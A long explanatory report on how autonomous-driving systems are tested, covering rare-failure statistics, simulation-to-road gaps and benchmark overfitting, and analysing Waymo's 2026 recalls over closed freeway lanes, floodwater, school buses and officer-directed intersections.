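Testing many systems or changes raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, seven independent comparisons with no real differences have a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) ran every driving model on the same 100 familiar and 100 altered episodes, with identical routes and seeds. It compared matched episodes and applied the Holm correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the rest. With seven comparisons, the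 smallest p-value must be below 5% ÷ 7, or about 0.7%, the next below 5% ÷ 6, or about 0.8%, and so on.

### Failures too rare to find by random driving

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very large random test would contain few or none. Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability, and the arithmetic is the same as for 100 flawless runs. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

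Showing that a system is somewhat safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true rate of fatal crashes were 20% lower than theirs, the fleet would need to drive more than five billion miles to show it. Over that distance, the fleet would have about 43 fatal crashes, compared with 54 for human drivers. The developers would also update the software many times along the way, and if an update changes how the system behaves, the miles driven with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

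Simulators make each mile cheaper but don't reduce the number of miles that random sampling requires. Importance sampling does, by creating dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic and correcting for this afterwards:

weight of a run = probability of its situation in traffic ÷ probability of its situation in the test

failure rate = sum of the weights of all failed runs ÷ number of runs

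Suppose a pedestrian steps out just ahead of the car in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and the system hits the pedestrian half the time. The true failure rate is one in 20,000, so 10,000 random runs would have a 61% chance of including no failures. If the tester makes the pedestrian step out in half of the runs, 1,000 runs should produce about 250 collisions. The tester then weights each collision by 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, which gives an estimated failure rate of 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 20,000. The 95% margin of error is about 11% of the estimate.

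The method depends on knowing which situations cause failures. Suppose the system also fails in another situation that occurs once in 20,000 ordinary runs but only once in a million test runs. A test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss it and underestimate the failure rate by half. If the situation did appear, that one run would have a weight of 50 and push the estimate above 5%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

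*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods of this family, previously used on simple research planners, to a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing learns which disturbances lead towards a failure, and the other method trains a generative model to produce such disturbances. Both found failures in situations where ordinary random testing found none. The study then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, so that engineers could reproduce the same type of failure in other scenes.

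Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The tester might first estimate how often the car comes within five metres of another vehicle, then how often those runs bring it within two metres, and so on until contact. If each of four stages has a probability of one in ten, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but the tester only has to observe a one-in-ten event at each stage. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about published test methods, describes a version that learns from real data how often different situations occur. The practitioners already used similar techniques, but found them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

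Search methods aim to find as many different failures as possible. They run scenarios, measure how close each comes to a collision, and modify the most dangerous ones. The two-stage method in *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) found its first collision after about 12 steps and produced about 310 collisions in 1,600 steps. These fell into 11 types on average, compared with five for AV-Fuzzer, an older tool.

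The 19% obtained by dividing 310 by 1,600 is not a failure rate. The search keeps returning to situations that have already caused trouble, so one weakness can produce hundreds of collisions. *Dynasto*, for example, reduced about 200 distinct failures to roughly 12 patterns for each system tested. A better search would also raise the percentage without any change in the driving system. Most importantly, the search doesn't record how often its scenarios occur in traffic, so the result can't be corrected by weighting each scenario by its probability.

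Scenarios in which a search finds a failure also need to be rerun. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that inconsistent simulator results are common and can substantially change the outcome of randomised searches. A collision that happens once in ten identical runs may still reveal a real weakness. A search that runs each scenario only once may miss the collision and discard the scenario, or it may detect the collision and spend hundreds of steps on variations of a chance event.

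## How far simulated results carry over to the road

A collision in a simulator matters only if the same system could have a similar one on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between a simulated drive and the corresponding real one the reality gap. Tests miss failures and give testers false confidence when the simulator is easier to drive in than the road, and they produce false alarms when it creates problems the road doesn't have, which leaves engineers looking for faults that aren't in the car. *SimFusion* (2026), a search method that combines a fast simulator with a more detailed one, treats missed failures as the more serious error because a false alarm only wastes test time.

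Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. About three quarters propose a way to reduce it, but only 61 measure more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the images look can't show whether more realistic images would change a car's test result.

### What a simulated pass leaves untested

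Simulated tests most obviously lack real sensor data. In a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses said that simulators may miss real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise.

Simulated vehicles also respond differently from real ones. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares simulated laps with recorded runs of a self-driving race car at Monza. Including the track's slopes and banking brought the simulation closer to the recordings, even though both are slight.

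In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the driving software before it advances the clock, so even a slow network adds no delay in simulated time. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured computing times on a real van. Their small driving network and its image processing took 27 milliseconds per cycle, while a large vision-language model took about 580 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about eight metres.

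Other drivers may react in ways the simulator doesn't model, and the conflict the tester planned may never happen. Suppose a simulated cyclist crosses the road 8 seconds into the run. If the car being tested drives slowly and arrives after 11 seconds, it finds the road clear and passes without meeting the cyclist. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this closed-loop drift and proposes a program that adjusts the traffic during the run to preserve the intended conflict. At a minimum, testers should check that the conflict occurred before they count a pass.

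### Road users the recording car never saw

In log replay, the simulator rebuilds a scene from a real car's recording. Suppose the recording car waited behind a delivery van while a cyclist approached in the opposite lane. The van hid the cyclist, who turned into a driveway before coming into view, so the recording doesn't contain her. In the simulator, the opposite lane is empty, and a planner that pulls out to pass the van scores well for progress, although on the real street it would have met the cyclist head-on.

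A simulation can treat a space as empty because the recording missed someone there, which Canevaro and colleagues call "phantom empty space". This favours bold planners, because a planner that pulls out past a van can drive through such a space without registering a collision, while one that stays behind the van never enters it. Drone recordings avoid most of this problem.

A tester can use an ordinary recording to work out which parts of the road the recording car could see at each moment, then flag every run that entered an unseen part. If 90 of 100 runs succeed but 12 of the successes crossed unseen space, the true success rate across all 100 could be from 78% to 90%, even if everything else in the simulation is correct.

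Neural rendering, which creates new camera views from recorded ones, has a similar limit. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested driving systems in nuScenes scenes rebuilt with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured shapes that can be drawn from new positions. The images are reliable only near the recorded path, so the simulator ends a run if the car strays too far from it. A tester therefore can't use such a scene to check whether a car finds its way round a closed street unless someone has also recorded the detour.

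### A policy from CARLA in a real van

Sim2Real-AD takes a policy trained in CARLA and runs it in a real vehicle without further training on the road. Huang and colleagues used it to transfer two policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, to a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin.

Both policies are designed to use a perfect overhead picture of their surroundings, which a real vehicle doesn't have. Sim2Real-AD builds a substitute from the images of one front camera. A network labels the road, vehicles and other objects in each image, and a geometric calculation projects them onto a flat map.

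The policy's output also has to change, because the same steering angle turns a long van less sharply than a short car. In Sim2Real-AD, the policy chooses a speed and a curvature, and a separate program converts the curvature into a steering angle for the vehicle:

steering angle = arctan(curvature × wheelbase)

On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the simulated car, which has a wheelbase of 2.875 metres, needs a steering angle of about 8.2 degrees. The van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and needs about 10.4 degrees. Calibrating the van took around 30 minutes, and recording the route took another five.

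The researchers trained each policy in CARLA's Town 2 with the new controls and then continued its training with the camera-based picture. They tested the van on two streets on one day in December 2025, with a safety driver and a 15 km/h speed limit. Each policy attempted each task 20 times.

| Task on the road | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
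| Pass a static obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Respond to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in four of DriveVLM-RL's attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 75% of its 20 attempts there, but with so few attempts, the 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 89%.

DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts, or 82%, when it drove a van on the road. In simulated Town 2, the version with the camera-based picture and new controls succeeded in 27% of runs. These rates can't be compared directly because the van's tasks were much easier, on straight or gently curving streets with none of the dense traffic or traffic lights of Town 2. In the simulation, 13 of the 30 runs ended because the car ran a red light, a weakness that the road tasks couldn't reveal.

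### Separating sensors from streets

In unfamiliar simulated towns, the Sim2Real-AD version did as badly as the original DriveVLM-RL policy, succeeding in 0–10% of runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gap has two parts, one from sensors and vehicle dynamics and the other from road layout and traffic.

| | Layouts similar to training | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensors and car | 57% originally, 27% with the camera-based picture and new controls | 0–10% |
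| Real camera and van | 75–90% on three simple tasks | Not tested |

The tests in the new towns used no real sensors, so real sensors can't have caused the failures there. The van's results show that a policy can work with a real camera and a different vehicle when the streets are simple. A developer whose system fails in new towns should therefore add more varied streets to its training before buying better cameras.

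Huang and colleagues' proposal that the two parts are independent is less certain. An inaccurate overhead picture may do little harm on a straight street but a lot at an unfamiliar junction. Testing the van on new layouts would help settle this. The study also has no simulated copy of the Madison streets, so we can't calculate how much performance the policy lost when it moved from simulation to the road.

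The researchers support the transfer with a mathematical lower bound:

reward on the road ≥ reward in simulation − C₁ × image-labelling error − C₂ × control error − C₃ × δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

The rewards are expected totals over a drive. δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the overhead pictures on the road differ from those in the last stage of training, and γ is the weight the policy gives to future rewards. With γ at its training value of 0.98, the last term equals 2,500 × C₃ × δ, so even a 1% difference subtracts 25 × C₃. Unless C₃ is very small, the formula is more useful for listing sources of error than for predicting how well the van will drive.

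### Matched runs in simulation and on the road

A tester can measure the gap directly by running the same system through the same event on a road and in a simulator. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves, using real driving logs and a simulator that builds neural reconstructions of the recorded scenes. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the car's average distance from the lane centre.

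A high correlation doesn't mean that the values are equal. If the simulator always showed two metres more clearance than the road, the correlation would be perfect and every value would be wrong. Luo and colleagues use the paired events to correct for such errors, then add simulated events that have no new road measurement:

estimate = average of (real − β × simulated) over the pairs + β × average simulated value over the extra events

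Here β is a weight calculated from the pairs. With the best β, the variance of the estimate shrinks to this share of its original value:

1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

n is the number of pairs, k the number of extra simulated events and ρ the correlation. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, n was 138, k was 781 and ρ was 0.995, so the formula gives about 16%. Reaching the same precision with road data alone would have taken 807 real events. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall by only about a fifth. In a separate experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulated results helped hardly at all.

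The driving result is the strongest evidence here that a simulator can reproduce measurements from a road, but it covers only one driving policy and only averages. The road logs came from the same policy that drove in the simulator, so the simulated car probably stayed near the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. An average clearance of about ten metres also gives little information about the rare cases where the clearance is zero. Luo and colleagues say that the method doesn't yet cover such extremes, and that real test data often contain too many interesting cases to represent normal driving.

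Image quality can determine whether a driving system passes a closed-loop test. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports runs of one system on a real road, in a standard simulator, and in a simulator with neurally rendered images. The system never completed the scenario in the standard simulator but always completed it with the rendered images, where its path was also closer to the one on the road. The failures in the standard simulator therefore look like false alarms. The results are preliminary and don't show whether the simulator with rendered images would also reproduce real failures.

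### Can cheaper tests predict closed-loop results?

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers often use open-loop scores instead. In Lin and colleagues' tests, three driving systems made similar open-loop errors on real and rendered images. But when one of them, UniAD, drove in the rendered scenes, its prediction error grew much larger over time. This suggests that poor rendering isn't the main problem with relying on open-loop scores. *RealEngine* (2025), which presents another simulator built from real scenes, also reports lower scores in closed loop than in open loop.

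Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving much better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving methods on several benchmarks in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Average distance from the human driver's path had no significant relationship with the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's score, which checks the proposed path for collisions, road departures and progress, ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive.

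Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a test of recovery. The planner first proposes a four-second path from a real scene. It then plans again from several nearby positions, for which the researchers have rendered the camera images in advance. The closer a position is to the end of the planner's first path, the more it counts:

combined score = first score × weighted average of the later scores

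weight of a position ∝ e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

d is the distance from the end of the first path, and σ² is 0.1 in the standard version. With distances in metres, a position half a metre away gets 29% of the weight of an exact match, and one a metre away gets less than 1%. The prepared positions are five metres apart along the road, however, so even the nearest one may be more than two metres from where the planner would have ended up.

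The next table shows how closely the tests agree. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and the results from Wang and colleagues are correlations between rankings.

| Study | What it compares | Test | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 driving methods | Distance from the human's path | Bench2Drive | −0.36, not significant |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 driving methods | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive | 0.90 |
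| Cao and colleagues | 83 planners | One planned path | nuPlan closed loop | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 planners | Path plus nearby positions | nuPlan closed loop | 0.89 |
| Luo and colleagues | 138 events with one policy | Rendered simulation | Real road | 0.995 |

Only the last row uses a road as the reference. The other rows show how well one artificial test predicts the results of another, and both tests could miss the same real problem.

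The 0.89 correlation also doesn't validate the rendered images, because the planners in that comparison used nuPlan's object positions and maps, not camera images. The comparison included very simple planners, such as ones that keep a constant motion. These score far below the good planners in both tests, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

### Rankings and absolute rates

Systems' rankings generally carry over better than their scores. In Wang and colleagues' data, UniAD scored 83.4 on NAVSIM and 45.8 on Bench2Drive, but it ranked last of the eight methods on both. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 25 had the same order on both benchmarks.

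All three reversals were among the 12 pairs whose NAVSIM scores were within three points of each other. A small lead on NAVSIM is therefore weak evidence that a system will also lead in closed-loop tests.

SafeDrive's rank changed the most, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for cautious driving, but they also say that the version of the driving score they used reports slow driving separately, so the explanation is uncertain. If caution is the reason, the lower rank doesn't necessarily mean that SafeDrive would be less safe on the road.

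In Madison, DriveVLM-RL did better than VLM-RL both in the simulator and on the road. The simulated difference was tiny, with 8 successes in 30 runs against 6 in 30. On the road, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 49 of 60 runs and VLM-RL in 21 of 60. With only two policies, there is also a 50% chance that the order would match by luck.

Research on robot arms gives some further support. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies performed two tasks on a real robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its surroundings. The reconstruction underestimated their success rates but ranked the policies correctly in both tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares several simulated benchmarks with a real robot and finds that some preserve the policies' real-world ranking better than others. The benchmarks that preserve it better also tend to reproduce how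 policies fail when conditions change.

*SimFoundry* (2026) measures ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, the tester finds the systems that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference between its real success rate and theirs. The tester then averages these differences over all systems. Suppose three systems succeed in 90%, 80% and 78% of real runs. If the simulator swaps the last two, the result is (0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.3 points. If it swaps the first two, the result is 6.7 points, because choosing the wrong one would lower the real success rate by 10 points instead of 2.

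None of this shows that faults rank in the same order of severity on the road as in simulation. In the Volkswagen tests, for instance, the recordings didn't show which camera faults would be worst on the street. A simulation may correctly show which of two systems is better but be misleading about why the other fails.

### From a benchmark average to a failure rate on the road

Even in a perfect simulator, a benchmark average wouldn't equal the failure rate on the road, because difficult situations make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of normal driving. Half of Fail2Drive's routes, for example, contain an unusual change, regardless of how rare such changes are in traffic. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Gen-NCAP*, use generative models to place new objects in driving scenes and offer 300 scenarios of eight rare types. Such collections are good for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating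 how often trips would fail.

In this invented example, two systems have fixed failure rates in three types of situation.

| Situation | Share of situations on the road | System A fails | System B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Left turn across traffic | 4.9% | 2% | 2% |
| Blocked lane | 0.1% | 30% | 3% |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **10.7%** | **1.8%** |
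| **Average with real frequencies** | | **0.22%** | **0.58%** |

System A fails about six times as often as System B when all driving scenarios have equal weight, but System B fails more than twice as often as System A when the weights match how often each scenario occurs on the road, because most driving consists of following traffic. Even the ranking of two systems can therefore depend on the weights.

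The frequencies have to come from the area where the cars will operate. If blocked lanes made up 1% of situations instead of 0.1%, and following traffic made up correspondingly less, System A's failure rate would rise from 0.22% to 0.49%. To calculate failures per kilometre, the tester also needs to know how many situations a car meets in that distance. At five situations per kilometre, a 0.22% failure rate is about 1.1 failures per 100 kilometres.

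Now suppose that 0.2% of situations are of a type nobody listed, such as a fire hose across the road, and they replace some of the ordinary following. If System A fails in half of them, its failure rate on the road rises to 0.32%, but its benchmark score stays the same. Better weights can't correct this, because the tester has no failure rate for a situation that isn't in the test. Road data can reveal such situations, and the tester can then add them to the list.

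### When everyone uses the same test set

A public test set becomes less informative as developers keep using it. If a developer trains 20 versions of a system, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each one on 100 independent runs, the best version will typically score about 87% by chance. On new routes, it should score around 80%.

If a system always fails at one roundabout in the test set, developers may add similar roundabouts to the training data or change a rule until the system passes. The change may improve its driving more generally, but rerunning the same test can't show whether it helps at other roundabouts. The same problem arises across a research field when many groups compare methods on the same few hundred routes and publish the ones that score best.

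*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving software openpilot to reconstructed scenes, better separates development from testing. Its developers used a development set to choose the training method, the rules for running the software and the final random seed, then used a contest's private leaderboard as the held-out test. Even a private test becomes less reliable if developers can submit as often as they like, because they can use each score to choose the next version. Organisers can reduce this problem by limiting submissions.

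Redrawing the routes regularly also helps, but not if the system has adapted to the simulator itself. A planner may learn that simulated drivers always leave a large gap, and it will then pass the test on every new route that uses the same traffic program. Testing in a second simulator can reveal this if its traffic behaves differently.

### Using simulation to rule systems out

Simulators let testers try dangerous situations without putting people at risk. The Madison tests needed a safety driver and a low speed limit even for simple tasks, and it would have been irresponsible to send a pedestrian in front of the van at 50 km/h. Simulators also let testers repeat a situation while changing only one thing, whereas on a road the light, traffic and pedestrians will have changed by the second attempt.

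These advantages make simulation particularly useful for rejecting systems before they reach a road. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate versions are unsafe, and a simulator detects 24 of them but wrongly rejects seven of the 70 safe ones. Of the 69 versions that remain, six are unsafe, so the unsafe share has fallen from 30% to about 9%. This makes the road tests much safer, although passing the simulation doesn't show that a particular version is safe.

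Before rejecting a version, testers should check that the simulator didn't cause the failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each scenario in three simulators and accepts a failure as real only if it occurs in all of them. This removes many false alarms, but it can also discard a real fault that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. A failure that appears in just one simulator is therefore still worth investigating, especially if it involves a collision.

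Once a version passes in simulation, testers can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's own computer processes simulated sensor data, which reveals delays. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives virtual traffic, so the steering and braking are real but a collision with that traffic harms nobody. If a version passes with the real computer but fails with the real car, engineers can start by checking the car's steering, brakes and position estimate.

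## What deployed robotaxis met, and how operators responded

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars in the United States entered closed freeway lanes, continued into floodwater and failed to stop on a police officer's order. Waymo filed four safety recalls over these events with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns every car it runs, so a recall means a software update or a new restriction, without a workshop visit.

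The recall filings give dates, causes and remedies, but operators publish little about their testing. The tests proposed below for each case are therefore this report's analysis, and Waymo may already have run some of them.

### Closed ramps in Phoenix and coned-off lanes near San Francisco

The June recall covers 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo describes 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed the adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction.

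Waymo says the cause may be that the driving system put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger interviewed in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* described a similar ride in May, when the car sped up with construction signs, lights and police in the distance.

Accounts of the recall differ on dates. The table follows NHTSA's (2026) letter acknowledging the recall and the two versions of the filing, which NHTSA dates June 17 and July 2.

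| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Waymo begins to review the Phoenix events and restricts freeway driving until it has better ways to learn of closures and respond to them |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, the day after the Bay Area events |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 12 | Date of Waymo's report in NHTSA's letter |
| June 16–29 | Waymo installs the new software on all driverless vehicles |
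| June 25 | Waymo begins to return to freeways |

US law requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Of June 12 and June 17, only June 12 falls within that limit, so it is probably the date of the original report.

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to freeways a month later than the filing does, starting in Phoenix on July 29. Both dates could be right if Waymo first drove without paying passengers, but the filing is the stronger source for when freeway driving resumed.

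In the June 17 version, Waymo was still planning its fix, which was to include software to keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car was inside one, plus new procedures for its staff. By July 2 the fix was finished. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction in advance and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

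### What a test of these closures would have to contain

The Phoenix events involved discovered closures. To reproduce them, a tester would need a route that uses the ramp, a map that shows it open, and a closure sign where road workers would put it. Some runs should have only the sign, because a car that can't interpret it may still stop for a barrier, and the test would miss the weakness. Other runs should show a sign that refers to the next ramp, so that a car can't pass the test by avoiding every ramp with an orange sign beside it.

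The Bay Area events need a different test design, because the gap between two cones on a freeway is easily wide enough for a car. US guidance lets road workers space cones along a closed lane at up to two feet for each mph of the speed limit, which is 130 feet (about 40 metres) at 65 mph. In the parked-car tests, the correct choice depended on whether the car could fit. A planner that judges gaps only by their size will choose wrongly here, because the car has to stay out of the closed lane even though it fits between the cones.

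Waymo's "and/or" leaves open which of the two causes mattered more. Four versions of the same scene would separate them.

| Cones closing the next lane | Hazard in the car's own lane | Correct response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep driving | A basic fault in lane keeping |
| Yes | No | Stay out of the closed lane | The car doesn't recognise the closure |
| No | Yes | Brake or change lanes | The car handles the hazard badly |
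| Yes | Yes | Brake, or use another open lane | If it passed the other three, the car ranks the two dangers wrongly |

The hazard could be debris, a slow lorry or a vehicle cutting in, since Waymo doesn't identify the hazards its cars were avoiding.

The test should also vary speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 65 mph needs about 4.7 times the distance it needs at 30 mph. Traffic close behind makes hard braking less attractive and the empty closed lane more attractive. Three cone spacings, three speeds, two levels of traffic, and day and night make 36 combinations. With four versions of each combination and ten runs per version, the test takes 1,440 runs, which is manageable in a simulator.

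### Closures after the fix

Within four months of the update, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from all freeways in the state. The DMV said it did so because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and one on Interstate 280 had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

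On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. Rivers reports that each recall affected 4,488 vehicles and that freeway trips were temporarily removed.

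These events are rare relative to the number of trips. Waymo reports more than half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.9 million over the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, which gives one closed-lane incident per 260,000 trips. If incidents were independent, a random sample of 100,000 trips would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, but Waymo doesn't give the number of freeway trips in these accounts. If a tenth of all trips used a freeway, the rate would be one incident per 26,000 freeway trips.

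The incidents weren't independent, though. The 13 events behind the June recall fell on three days, and three of the 11 later ones fell on one day. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes at a closure, whereas human drivers make different ones. A tester may therefore learn little more from seven cars entering closed lanes on one day than from one. Operators could limit these repeats by using an alert after the first wrong entry to send the rest of the fleet another way.

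After a recurrence like this, an acceptance test for the next fix should use closures its engineers have never seen, from other cities and with other cone layouts. If the system enters none of about 300 independent closures, that would show with 95% confidence that it enters at most one in 100. Even that rate may be too high, because a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week would enter ten of them.

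The police traffic break on Interstate 280 would need its own scenario. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop everyone behind them so that a crew can clear the road ahead. There may be no cones or signs, only slow vehicles with an empty road in front, which can look like an ordinary chance to overtake. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly used the shoulder. A good test would compare two matched runs, one with patrol cars flashing their lights and the other with slow lorries and a free passing lane. The car should stay behind the patrol cars but may overtake the lorries.

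### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

The flood recall of May 2026 covers 3,791 vehicles and follows a single event. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. TTNews places the event in San Antonio. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report May 1, but the posted filing is dated May 6.

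On the day of the event, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy didn't change how the cars respond to water. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall.

These restrictions depend on predicting where water will collect, and a blocked drain can flood a street that no forecast or map marks as risky. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April restrictions evidently hadn't fully solved the problem.

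A perception test alone would have missed this defect, since the car did detect the water. The test has to score how the car responds after detecting water, at several depths and speed limits. The car should drive through a shallow puddle and stop before deep water, and the tester can look for the depth at which its decision changes, as in the tests that separated commitment from competence. Waymo says the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, so the same test at 25 mph might have missed it.

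Testers should also vary how far away the car can first see the water. Braking moderately at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. Some floods should be on a straight road and others just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill. Floods placed out of sight show whether the car already slows down in heavy rain because it can't see far enough ahead.

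### Cars that stopped and then moved off

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

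The recall over manually directed traffic follows the same pattern. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondary account of the filing, describes a crash on May 8 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its software to address the problem on November 6.

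Both systems would pass a test that ends when the car stops. The tester has to keep the scene running until the reason for stopping has gone, and hide that reason for part of the time. In the scene with the officer, a lorry could block the car's view for one, three or ten seconds, and in some runs a second vehicle could approach unseen. The car should keep obeying the officer's signal to stop while the view is blocked. The test should also require the car to move off promptly when the officer waves it on, because otherwise a system that never restarts would get a perfect score.

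The school-bus fix has had the same problem as the freeway fix. Waymo completed it in November 2025, but most of the violations came later. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### How operators limit exposure

Banning freeway trips is the bluntest way to narrow the operational design domain, and one of the most reliable, because the car's map already shows which roads are freeways. While the ban lasts, the cars pose no risk to freeway workers. But they still encounter roadworks on city streets, and trips that would have used the freeway add to the traffic there. Weather limits are less reliable because the operator has to know about the rain before the car drives into it.

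Map changes can close a single ramp or flood-prone road to the fleet while leaving the rest of the area open. Their value depends on how quickly someone learns of the problem and every car receives the update. They also have to expire, because keeping a ramp closed on the map for weeks after the crew has left is safe but causes needless detours.

Closure feeds supply these changes directly from road authorities, and the US has a common data format for them, the Work Zone Data Exchange. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so an accurate feed could have kept the cars off those ramps even if they couldn't interpret the signs. But a crew that puts out its cones an hour early creates a closure the feed doesn't contain, and no schedule would have included the traffic break on Interstate 280. A tester should therefore run the same closure with a correct feed, a late one and none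 at all, to find out whether the car's safety depends on the feed being accurate.

Remote assistance, in which a person helps a car from a distance, works only if the connection holds, someone is free to answer and the car detects that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request help. Remote assistance is also less useful at high speed, because a car travelling at 65 mph covers almost 900 metres in 30 seconds. It is therefore better suited to getting a car out of a closure than to keeping it from entering one.

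Remote assistance can also become overloaded when many cars meet the same problem. CBS News mentions Waymo cars shutting down during a power outage in San Francisco, and such an outage can darken traffic signals across a whole district. If a city had 1,000 robotaxis, each requesting help once every ten hours, and each request took a minute, fewer than two staff would be busy on average. If a power cut made every car request help once every ten minutes, that average would rise to 100. Testing one car at one dark signal can't reveal this overload. The test needs to include the whole fleet's requests and a realistic number of staff, and to check what the cars do while they wait, especially whether they block the intersection.

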